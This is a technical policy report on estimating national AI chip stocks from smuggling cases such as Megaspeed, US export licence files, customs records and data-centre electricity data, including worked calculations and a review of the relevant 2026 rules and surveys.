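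The missing chips could have been in storage. US inspectors who visited Malaysia in late 2024 found servers still in crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion*. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses, but did not say how many chips it found in them. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules.

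The customs data may also be incomplete. More than half of the 136,000 GPUs recorded as imports were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older models. But Nvidia found only a few thousand Blackwells on its visits, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). If that is right and the 86,000 figure comes from the same visits, Nvidia found more older chips than customs had recorded. Some imports must then be missing from the customs data, and the real gap would be larger than 50,000. However, Cryptopolitan was retelling Bloomberg's story and may have got this detail wrong.

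Nvidia's sales records don't settle the matter. Stanciuc reports that the company's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was also 50,000 too low. This may be the same gap, but a sale missing from Nvidia's count doesn't mean that a chip is missing. The Malaysian import records show that the GB300 batch arrived five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed, a shipment that Nvidia's own controls apparently missed.

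Governments are also trying to trace the hardware. US Commerce Department investigators opened a case in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and helped conduct an on-site check that June, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). Singapore's police concluded that they could not rely on declarations made in Singapore and needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that it has received little information about the American company Supermicro, which supplied servers. In Malaysia, the trade ministry and customs are checking whether imported chips left the country, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

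In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors unsealed charges against three people, alleging that they diverted Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. One is awaiting trial and two are fugitives (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The allegations make it less likely that all 50,000 missing chips are in storage. They don't establish that these chips were the ones diverted, because prosecutors say other companies placed the orders, and those servers may never have appeared among Megaspeed's imports.

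### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates of that total. One starts from indictments and press investigations involving chips that left legitimate supply chains. The other uses reporting on the Chinese resale market and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells.

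The known diversion cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases dominate: the Supermicro prosecution, at about 141,000, and Megaspeed, at about 111,000. Epoch AI discounts both, because half of the Supermicro servers and all of the missing Megaspeed chips might not have reached China. It then assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate and that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of diversion. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

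(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this half of the estimate. The detection rate affects the result most. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate and 190,000 at 80%. There is little direct evidence for the rate, which Epoch AI based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and one of its notes gives 60% instead of 80% as the top of the range. Counting all of Megaspeed's missing chips as smuggled, rather than none, adds about 355,000, so a better inventory of that one company would noticeably improve the estimate for China.

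The resale estimate has a median of 700,000. Its method comes largely from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That looks far below Epoch AI's 660,000, but it covers one year instead of two and counts chips rather than computing power. On the same basis the results are close:

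| 2024 only | Grunewald and Fist | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |

The remaining difference in H100-equivalents arises mostly because Epoch AI assumes fewer old A100 chips. Epoch AI's total also includes 480,000 H100-equivalents from 2025, when it thinks about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. Its range for 2024 is narrower than CNAS's partly because it also used evidence from indictments. Half of Epoch AI's estimate uses the CNAS method and some of the same press reports, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

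### The effect on national totals

Diversion barely affects a world total based on sales, because a smuggled chip has already been sold once. It moves chips from one country's count to another's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives the following totals:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | Share missing from a count of legal and domestic chips |
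|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

Malaysia's import records would instead overstate its compute, because they would include chips that are no longer there. The SemiWiki forum post *Nvidia AI chip shipments to Malaysia break new record* puts the country's GPU imports in the first four months of 2025 at $6.45 billion, which would be about 190,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's average price. Losing 50,000 would offset about a quarter of those imports, though some of Megaspeed's chips went to Indonesia.

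On-site checks could reduce both errors, but only counting the machines in a building doesn't show which ones should be there. Malaysia's trade ministry has said that its visits to data centres don't clear a company of wrongdoing. The owner may also refuse access. Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that Megaspeed had resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

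Serial numbers would make an inspection much more informative. Suppose sales records list 17,000 eight-GPU servers, and 37% of them are missing. If an inspector picks ten serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those servers, there is about a 99% chance that at least one is missing. If only 5% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 60 serial numbers for a 95% chance of finding a missing server. The list has to come from the seller or customs, because the owner's inventory might leave out the missing servers. Serial numbers also prevent inspectors from counting a server twice if it moves between visits.

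BIS could build such a list. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify it whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. A licence requirement that BIS extended in November 2026 to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, will produce some of the same information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Checking the list in person is harder. When Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They therefore also recommend software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, so BIS could check far more chips than its officers could visit.

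## Reading export licence files

An export licence file names the buyer of a chip and often the place where it will run, neither of which appears in published customs totals. But the file describes a sale the exporter hopes to make, and many licensed goods never ship.

### When a chip needs a licence

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on the chip, the destination and the buyer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security sorts goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers powerful chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. A data centre chip falls under 3A090 if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. ECCNs are separate from customs codes, so two servers under customs code 8471.50 can have different licence requirements.

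Exporters need a licence to send such chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, to much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and since November 2026 to five more countries. They generally don't need one for Japan or Germany, unless the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. An exporter would therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt. Exporters can also need a licence because of how the chips will be used, as they now do for some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

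American licensing law also applies to chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November changes, notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced chips. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need an American licence. It would appear in BIS's licence files, Taiwan's export records and Malaysia's import records, but not in US customs data, which cover only goods that enter or leave the United States. An analyst who compared BIS licences for Malaysia with US exports to Malaysia would find many chips missing from the export data for this reason alone.

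### What an application contains

Exporters apply through a BIS website. The main fields are useful in different ways:

| Field | What it can tell an analyst | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Item and ECCN | The chip's model and computing power | Several models share an ECCN |
| Quantity | The most chips the licence could cover | It is an estimate, and the unit may be a server |
| Value | A price per chip | The price may include the rest of the server |
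| Purchaser and intermediaries | Who will handle the chips | They may never use them |
| Ultimate consignee and end user | Where the chips will go and who will run them | The end user may rent them to others |
| End use | Whether the chips are for AI | It is a statement of intent |

BIS warns against treating the quantities on licences as exports. In *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), a statement sent to Congress with some licensing data, BIS explained that licences generally last four years, that exporters give good-faith estimates of what they will ship over that time, and that "a substantial number of licenses are not fully utilized". Dividing a licence's quantity by four therefore doesn't give annual shipments. BIS also noted that a restricted company named in a file may be only an intermediary.

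BIS sends applications to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each can recommend approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. BIS returns an application without action when it can't fix a crucial deficiency in the paperwork. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a dispute process before BIS records the decision. An exporter can correct a returned application and file it again, so adding up the chips requested across applications may count the same chips twice.

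The records are also spread across three systems, described in *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, the other departments review them in a classified one, and BIS keeps its background reports on foreign companies on a separate classified site. An official who searched only the unclassified system could miss a warning that the buyer was a front company.

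Licence conditions can be hard to trace too. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed on those conditions. BIS acknowledged this for five of them and said the conditions repeated the exporter's assurances or didn't apply to the transaction. An analyst should read the licence as issued, because a condition that delays or limits shipments can matter as much as the licensed quantity.

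Even a simple total takes work to produce. *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), a BIS summary of its China licensing, describes past data collection as heavily manual and built around a system designed mainly in 2006. BIS acknowledged that this increased the risk of inconsistent results.

### The 879,868 chips approved for China

Licence data are easy to misread, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of 19 November 2026 shows. The committee's chairman released the data under a power in export control law. BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

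Those four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The committee's tables label these entries "Approved, not shipped". *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire as saying that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" went to companies on the list. His figure matches the share of approvals, but the tables don't show these chips as shipped.

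Other evidence gives a rough idea of how many chips actually shipped. Two of the steps below come from Reuters reporting that AsiaOne summarises. The July testimony comes from Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026), and the revenue figure comes from Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

| Date | Evidence | H200s delivered |
|---|---|---|
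| May 2026 | Reuters reports that about ten Chinese companies have clearance to buy | None |
| July | The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, tells Congress of "very few shipments against licenses" | Very few |
| Later in 2026 | Reuters reports that several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each | Tens of thousands |
| November | Nvidia reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its latest quarter | Perhaps 71,000 to 89,000 |

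The last row is a calculation. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites a reported price of $27,000 per H200 for Chinese buyers, and American online prices of up to $34,000:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000

$2.4 billion ÷ $34,000 ≈ 71,000

This estimate assumes that all the revenue came from H200s. It leaves out AMD's sales and the few chips Nvidia delivered in earlier quarters, and some of the chips may have shipped under licences that BIS approved after May. Still, deliveries were probably around a tenth of the approvals.

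The difference greatly affects estimates of China's stock of AI compute. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so adding all the approved chips would raise that total by 46%, while adding 71,000 to 89,000 would raise it by 4% or 5%. AMD's MI325X has about 1.3 times the TPP of an H200, so the approvals would represent somewhat more computing power if many were for AMD chips.

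Under these licences, Chinese companies could receive at most 879,868 chips, of which no more than 150,000 could go to Tencent. This ceiling doesn't apply to China's whole stock, which also includes smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and earlier imports. It's also a poor forecast of shipments, because the seller may decide not to ship and the Chinese government may not approve the imports. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that the company would send no more licensed Hopper products to China, and Nvidia reportedly paused H200 production in March while it waited for Chinese import approvals.

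The 3.4 million chips requested are an even worse measure of how much hardware exists. The Institute for Progress estimated in March that Nvidia had at most about 950,000 H200s in inventory, less than a third of the number requested. BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 2.5 million, since some applications may still have been pending and exporters may have withdrawn or refiled others.

The company names in a licence file also need checking. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Defense Department added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. Anyone matching licences to a list of restricted companies should therefore use the list as it stood on the date of approval. Some of the parties may also be middlemen. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia had asked to sell through companies that the committee considers possible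 smuggling fronts. If BIS had approved such a sale, the buyer's address might not show where the chips ended up.

### Matching licences to shipments

The best way to find out how much of a licence an exporter has used is to match it with export declarations. A company shipping licensed goods from the United States files a declaration in the Automated Export System, which includes the licence number, the ECCN, the quantity, the value and the recipient. An official with access to both files can then:

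1. Take the licence number, approved quantity and recipient from the licence file.
2. Find every export declaration with that number.
3. Convert servers and baseboards into chips.
4. Add up the chips and subtract the total from the approved quantity.
5. Check that the recipient and the value per chip agree with the licence.

Suppose BIS approves the export of 20,000 H200s to one buyer. Two declarations list the licence number, one for 500 servers and the other for 750 baseboards. Each server and each baseboard has eight chips, so the exporter has shipped 10,000 chips and used half of the licence. Someone who added up the declared units would get 1,250 and conclude that the exporter had used only about 6% of the licence.

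Outsiders can't do this matching because both files are confidential, but Congress can get closer. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. Such a list would be much more useful for estimating China's stock if it also included the quantity shipped to date under each licence.

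A match proves that the chips left the United States, but not that they reached the end user. BIS sometimes checks delivery in person, but it made only 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023 across all controlled goods, including checks made before it had issued a licence. It processed 37,943 licence applications that year.

Chips that go from Taiwan to Malaysia have no US export declaration to match. BIS would need shipping records from the licence holder, which must keep them for five years, or help from Taiwanese or Malaysian customs. These records may not include the American licence number. The analyst would then have to match them by company, model, quantity and date, which gets difficult when one buyer has several licences for the same chip.

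### Data from the January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips created much better data than most licences provide. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an applicant to state how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. The bureau needs this number to enforce the rule's 50% cap, but it is also useful for measuring the American stock of the chip.

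The Institute for Progress had to use sales data to estimate how many H200s American customers had received. It calculated that the cap could allow exports of between 787,000 and one million H200s, which implies an American total of roughly 1.6 million to 2 million. BIS should have Nvidia's own figure. That figure would still be a total of past shipments rather than the installed stock, and Nvidia has a reason to overstate it because a higher total raises the cap.

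The number of approved chips is not a sound basis for estimating American shipments, because it includes AMD chips and BIS did not have to approve the full number the cap allowed. This is true even though the estimate would fall within the range above: if the 879,868 approved chips were half of American shipments, the total would be about 1.76 million.

Applicants also have to report:

- the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, connection speed and peak power use
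- any changes to those specifications since the chip's launch
- the buyer's physical security and customer checks
- remote users connected to China, Russia and six other places

The peak power figure helps in estimating the number of chips from electricity records. The specifications are also more reliable than those in an ordinary application, because an independent American laboratory has to confirm them before each shipment, though it can test a sample instead of every chip. The exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate before the goods leave, so BIS has evidence of each planned shipment as well as the original licence. If a certificate has no matching export declaration, the shipment may be late or cancelled.

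The rule relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States, so sellers can't use it to send H200s directly from Taiwan to China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff says in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that companies must first import foreign-made chips into the United States and pay the 25% duty. A lawfully exported H200 should therefore appear in an import entry under 9903.79.01 and then in an export declaration with a licence number.

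Outsiders can use the Census Bureau's duty figures to check Nvidia's revenue. If importers had declared the full sale price, $2.4 billion of chips would have generated $600 million in duty. A much lower total wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer chips had shipped. Nvidia could have declared a lower value on import than it later charged the Chinese buyer, or imported some of the chips in an earlier quarter.

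### New licence files for five countries

On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring licences to export or re-export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that made the change, describes these countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

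No licence is needed for chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States, provided that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips files reports. A single data centre campus in Malaysia could therefore produce licence files for a Malaysian tenant's chips and reports for an American tenant's. An analyst counting only licences would miss the American cloud companies, which are among the world's largest buyers of accelerators.

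The reports could be better evidence than the licences if they give the number of chips delivered and the delivery dates. A report that only confirmed the buyer's nationality would add little to a count. Statistical agencies and researchers can ask for the chip numbers and dates in comments on the rule, which BIS is accepting until January 2027.

Adding two licence files together could count some chips twice. Suppose a Malaysian company receives 5,000 chips under one licence and later sells 2,000 of them to another Malaysian company under a second. The files cover 7,000 chips, but only 5,000 entered the country. Serial numbers would show which chips appear in both files. Without them, the analyst should separate imports from domestic transfers and use only imports to measure growth in the national stock.

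The new files also don't cover chips that were already in place on 19 November. Morrison Foerster notes that a temporary exemption allows some shipments already on their way to arrive without a licence, so some later arrivals will be missing too. For the first few years, analysts will need to combine the files with earlier import records to estimate the total.

### Sales that leave no file

Exporters' expectations affect which sales appear in licence files. BIS publishes its policies, so companies know roughly which applications it will refuse, and they mostly submit ones with a good chance of approval. So the approval rate can be high even when the policy is strict. If no company applies to sell Nvidia's B200 to China, the files will show no demand for it, even though smugglers are finding buyers there for Blackwell chips.

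Approval rates also depend on whether they are calculated by number of applications or by value. Between 2018 and 2023, BIS and the other departments reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List. They approved 67% of the applications, but those made up only 38% of the total value, according to figures in BIS's 2024 summary.

Chips for American data centres never need an export licence, and neither do most chips for Europe or Japan. Adding up every BIS licence would therefore leave out most of the world's accelerators. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have filled some of this gap by requiring licences for exports to much more of the world, but BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

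Rule changes also affect comparisons between years. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip limits that BIS had introduced a year earlier, and the government has changed the requirements several times since:

| Date | Change | Effect on licence files |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts the most powerful chips for China | H100 sales need a licence, but Nvidia's slower-connecting H800 doesn't |
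| October 2023 | BIS revises the limits and adds destinations | H800 sales need a licence |
| April 2025 | The government requires licences for Nvidia's H20 | H20 sales to China enter the files |
| January 2026 | BIS starts reviewing H200 applications case by case | More companies apply, although the licence requirement already existed |
| November 2026 | BIS adds five countries | Sales to Malaysia and the other four enter the files |

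An analyst who plotted licensed chips for China from 2022 to 2025 could mistake the addition of the H800 and H20 for growing demand.

In August 2020 BIS extended its licence requirement for the Chinese company Huawei to many foreign-made goods. Applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, partly because BIS had also added many more companies to the list. The approvals in 2021 were worth $222 billion, compared with the roughly $150 billion of goods the United States exported to China that year. The approvals included foreign-made consumer products, and BIS lists office furniture and exercise equipment among the items it approved for Huawei.

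For accelerators, it is safer to follow one model and one destination between rule changes, such as H200s for China since January 2026. When a new rule brings more sales into the files, the analyst should start a new series and use customs or company sales data to estimate the sales missing from the old one.

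## Converting electricity use into an estimate of chips

Licence and customs files rarely show whether a chip is running. A running chip draws power, though, and a utility usually meters it. An analyst who knows how much electricity a data centre used in a year can estimate how many accelerators it holds, given four other numbers:

chips = annual energy × AI share ÷ (8,760 hours × PUE × average load × power per chip)

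Dividing a year's energy use by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the site's average power. Multiplying by the AI share removes ordinary computing, and dividing by power usage effectiveness (PUE) removes cooling and electrical losses, which leaves the average power of the AI servers. Servers don't run at full load all year, so the analyst divides by their average load, as a fraction of their peak, to get the power they would draw at full load. Dividing that by the full-load power of one chip, including its share of the rest of the server, gives the estimated number of chips.

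Suppose a site used 700,000 MWh last year and runs only AI workloads. Its PUE is 1.2, its average load is 0.7, and each H100 draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server's power.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 700,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours | 79.9 MW, the average for the whole site |
| × AI share of 1 | 79.9 MW |
| ÷ PUE of 1.2 | 66.6 MW, the average for the servers |
| ÷ average load of 0.7 | 95.1 MW, the servers at full power |
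| ÷ 1.4 kW per chip | About 68,000 chips |

If the site has newer chips that need 2 kW each, the last step gives about 48,000 instead.

### Finding a value for each term

**Energy and hours.** Utilities know each customer's consumption from billing but mostly keep it private, so outsiders often have only regional totals. Using 8,760 hours assumes that the site ran all year with the same equipment. If it opened on 1 July, the right figure is 4,416 hours, and 700,000 MWh would imply about 135,000 H100s. If a site is still adding chips, the formula gives the average number over the year, so a site that grew steadily from 20,000 chips to 100,000 would be estimated at about 60,000. With monthly readings, an analyst can apply the formula to December alone and get much closer to the year-end number.

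**PUE** is the best documented of the four other terms. Google publishes an average of about 1.09 for its own data centres, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's national model, described below, averages about 1.4 for 2023. Using 1.4 instead of 1.1 lowers the estimated chip count by 21%, which is a small error for this method. PUE counts the fans inside a server as computing equipment, so the power per chip has to include them.

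AI's share of electricity use is close to 1 at a campus that one AI company built for itself. For a regional or national total, the share is mostly guesswork. In 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that AI used 10% to 20% of data centres' energy. In Berkeley's model, servers with accelerators used more than 40 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of megawatt-hours) in 2023, out of 176 TWh for all data centres.

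The 176 TWh total in the Berkeley figures includes cooling, but the 40 TWh for AI does not. At a PUE of 1.4, computing equipment used about 126 TWh, so the AI share of that was about 32%. An analyst who instead put 23% (40 divided by 176) into the formula would in effect divide by PUE twice and get a chip count 29% too low.

Estimating the share from the number of chatbot queries doesn't work any better. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that studies of the energy per query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. Even with an exact count of queries, the estimate could therefore vary by a factor of more than 12.

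**Average load.** The load must be expressed as a fraction of the same peak used for the power per chip. Large customers usually pay for both their energy and their highest demand, so a bill contains an average and a peak. If the example site's highest demand was 94 MW, its average of 79.9 MW is 85% of that, and 0.85 seems the right figure as long as the power per chip refers to the same peak.

If the 1.4 kW per chip comes from a manufacturer's rating, an average load of 0.85 is too high. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured a server with eight H100s while it trained AI models, and it never drew more than about 8.4 kW, or 82% of its 10.2 kW rating. A site that averages 85% of that peak therefore averages about 70% of its rated power. Using 0.85 instead of 0.7 would lower the analyst's estimate from 68,000 chips to 56,000.

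Idle servers draw some power and busy ones rarely reach their rated power, so a load of 0.7 doesn't mean that 30% of the chips are idle.

**Power per chip.** The power figure for each chip has to include its share of the central processors, memory, fans and networking. An eight-H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, and switches and storage bring that to roughly 1.4 kW. Using only the H100's own limit of 700 watts here would give 136,000 chips, twice the right answer. NVIDIA rates its eight-B200 server at about 14.3 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip, so 2 kW is reasonable for a B200 with its share of the network. Neither figure suits a Google site full of TPUs, so the analyst also has to know which chips are in the building.

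Combining plausible ranges for each term gives a rough estimate of the total uncertainty. If an analyst knows that the site does only AI and has the exact energy figure, but knows only that PUE is between 1.1 and 1.4, the load between 0.5 and 0.9, and the power per chip between 1.3 and 2 kW, the chip count could be anywhere from about 32,000 to about 112,000. All three terms are unlikely to be at the low or high ends of their ranges together, so the true range is narrower. The load contributes the most uncertainty and has the least public data.

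### From chips to computing power

The newer chips in the example need 43% more power each than an H100, but they do much more than 43% more work. A B200's TPP is about 2.27 times the H100's. The same 700,000 MWh can therefore represent very different amounts of computing power:

| | H100s at 1.4 kW | B200s at 2 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, if AI uses all the computing electricity | 68,000 | 48,000 |
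| H100-equivalents | 68,000 | 108,000 |
| Chips, if AI uses half | 34,000 | 24,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 34,000 | 54,000 |

The site with B200s has 30% fewer chips and 59% more computing power. If an operator replaced every H100 with B200s drawing the same total power, metered electricity use would not change. Growth in electricity use therefore understates growth in computing power whenever operators are adopting a new generation of chips, as they have been continuously for the past few years.

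Halving the AI share halves every figure. Without knowing the AI share or the chip generation, someone who knew only the 700,000 MWh could estimate no more precisely than 34,000 to 108,000 H100-equivalents. Even rough evidence about the generation helps a lot. If half of the AI electricity goes to each generation, the site holds about 58,000 chips, equivalent to 88,000 H100s. Delivery dates are often enough to guess the split, since a hall that opened in 2023 can't have opened with Blackwells.

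### What American electricity data can support

The longest-running American source is Form EIA-861, an annual survey of companies that sell or deliver electricity. EIA (2025) proposed extending it and nine other electric power surveys for another three years. EIA publishes each utility's sales by state and customer type (residential, commercial, industrial and transport). Most data centres count as commercial customers, as do offices, shops and hospitals.

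The form is therefore better at showing where data centres are growing than how much electricity they use. The Connecticut General Assembly (2025), summarising EIA data, notes that growth in commercial electricity demand between 2019 and 2023 was concentrated in a few states such as Virginia and Texas, while demand in others was flat or falling. EIA put Virginia's increase at about 14 TWh. If all of that were AI, the H100 figures used above would imply about 1.4 million H100s in Virginia at the end of 2023, little more than a year after the chip began shipping. Clearly, most of the increase was not AI, and much of it was ordinary cloud computing. In Texas, some of the growth came from cryptocurrency mining.

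The form is more useful for a small utility with one very large customer. Suppose a rural cooperative sold about 200,000 MWh a year to commercial customers for a decade, then 900,000 MWh in the year after an AI campus opened. The campus probably used the extra 700,000 MWh, and the formula gives the same 68,000 or 48,000 chips as in the example. This doesn't work in a big city, where the campus's use couldn't be separated from that of millions of other customers. It is also harder where customers can choose their supplier, as in most of Texas, because a campus's purchases may appear under a retail company that sells across the state.

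A new law should greatly improve EIA's Form 861. Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026) reported that the Senate had passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33. Utilities would have to report electricity sold to data centres separately, according to a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the act's sponsors. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that Congress completed passage on 1 December and that the act requires EIA to revise the form to include computing loads. The president signed the act on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

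With such a line on the form, an analyst would no longer have to guess how much of Virginia's commercial electricity sales went to data centres, but would still not know the share used for AI. "Computing loads" could also include cryptocurrency mines, whose specialised machines are useless for AI, and this would matter a great deal in Texas. EIA will have to define "computing loads" when it redesigns the form.

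### EIA's surveys of data centres

In March, EIA (2026) also announced three voluntary pilot studies to collect information directly from data centres, with online surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies that operate data centres in these places and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions cover energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling.

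The pilots can't produce a regional total, because a company with 20 data centres in Virginia could report on only one of them. They could still improve the formula, since even 50 good responses would give EIA a range of measured PUEs, and "server metrics" might include something about accelerators or load. Few facilities may respond, though, as only nine of 50 answered EIA's earlier pilot. By late November, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) had found no published results.

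The national survey is called the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, or Form EIA-872. EIA published the notice proposing it on 27 November 2026, observing that no existing source comprehensively measures energy use at data centres. Voltgrid News gives the main terms:

| Item | EIA's proposal |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment |
| Expected respondents | 1,400, each filing once a year |
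| Total time to respond | 12,200 hours a year, or about 8.7 hours each |
| First survey | 2027, about energy use in the previous year |
| Comments due | 26 January 2027 |

The 1 MW threshold is low enough for counting AI chips. One megawatt of computing equipment is about 700 H100s or 500 B200s, and large AI campuses are hundreds of times bigger. The survey would miss small university clusters and many server cupboards that have no accelerators to count.

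The threshold is for design capacity, so a new building can qualify while still mostly empty, and the next year's form will show how quickly it filled up. According to 商傳媒, a campus whose buildings share power and cooling counts as one facility, and so does a clearly separated area inside a building with other uses. The 1,400 responses may therefore cover many more than 1,400 buildings.

The notice leaves two large questions open, one of which is whether companies must answer the survey. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a reply in which EIA said it planned to develop a mandatory survey. Her office's letter in March had pointed to a 1974 law that lets EIA require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". EIA therefore seems to have the power to require answers and to intend to use it, but Voltgrid News found no statement in the notice that the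 survey would be compulsory. If the survey is voluntary and the operators of the biggest AI sites decline, it will be nearly useless for measuring AI compute, however many smaller operators reply.

The other is the list of questions, which the notice describes only as covering energy consumption and related physical and operational characteristics. EIA presumably plans to ask for more than total electricity use, since each response would take nearly nine hours. ARI wants Congress to require separate figures for computing equipment, cooling, power delivery and types of AI work, with training split from everyday use. Separating computing equipment from cooling and power delivery would give a measured PUE for every site. Splitting training from use would help with estimating the average load, because a long training run keeps servers busy, while customers' requests fall off at night and often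 don't.

Two additions would be more useful for counting chips than all of these: the electricity used by servers with accelerators, and the number of accelerators in them. The first would let an analyst drop the AI share and PUE from the formula, and the second would make the formula unnecessary except as a check on the answers. Operators or their tenants know both numbers. EIA plans to publish only aggregate results, so even a perfect questionnaire would give outsiders national or perhaps regional figures, but not figures for individual sites.

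### Ireland, the European Union and Germany

Ireland, unlike the United States, has a national total for data centre electricity use based on meter readings. Its Central Statistics Office identifies the data centres among the grid's customers and has added up their readings for each quarter since 2015. Data centres used about 7,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, or 22% of all metered electricity in the country, up from 5% in 2015. The total doesn't depend on a questionnaire, so non-response isn't a problem.

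The Irish total, though, gives only an upper limit on AI compute. At a PUE of 1.2 and a load of 0.7, it would power 680,000 H100s if Irish data centres ran nothing else, but most of them were built mainly for ordinary cloud services and company websites. Each percentage point of AI's share of the electricity corresponds to about 6,800 H100s, or 4,800 B200s, so a share between 5% and 15% would mean 34,000 to 102,000 H100s. This factor-of-three uncertainty comes from the AI share, so more precise meter readings would not narrow it, and the readings are probably already accurate to within a few per cent.

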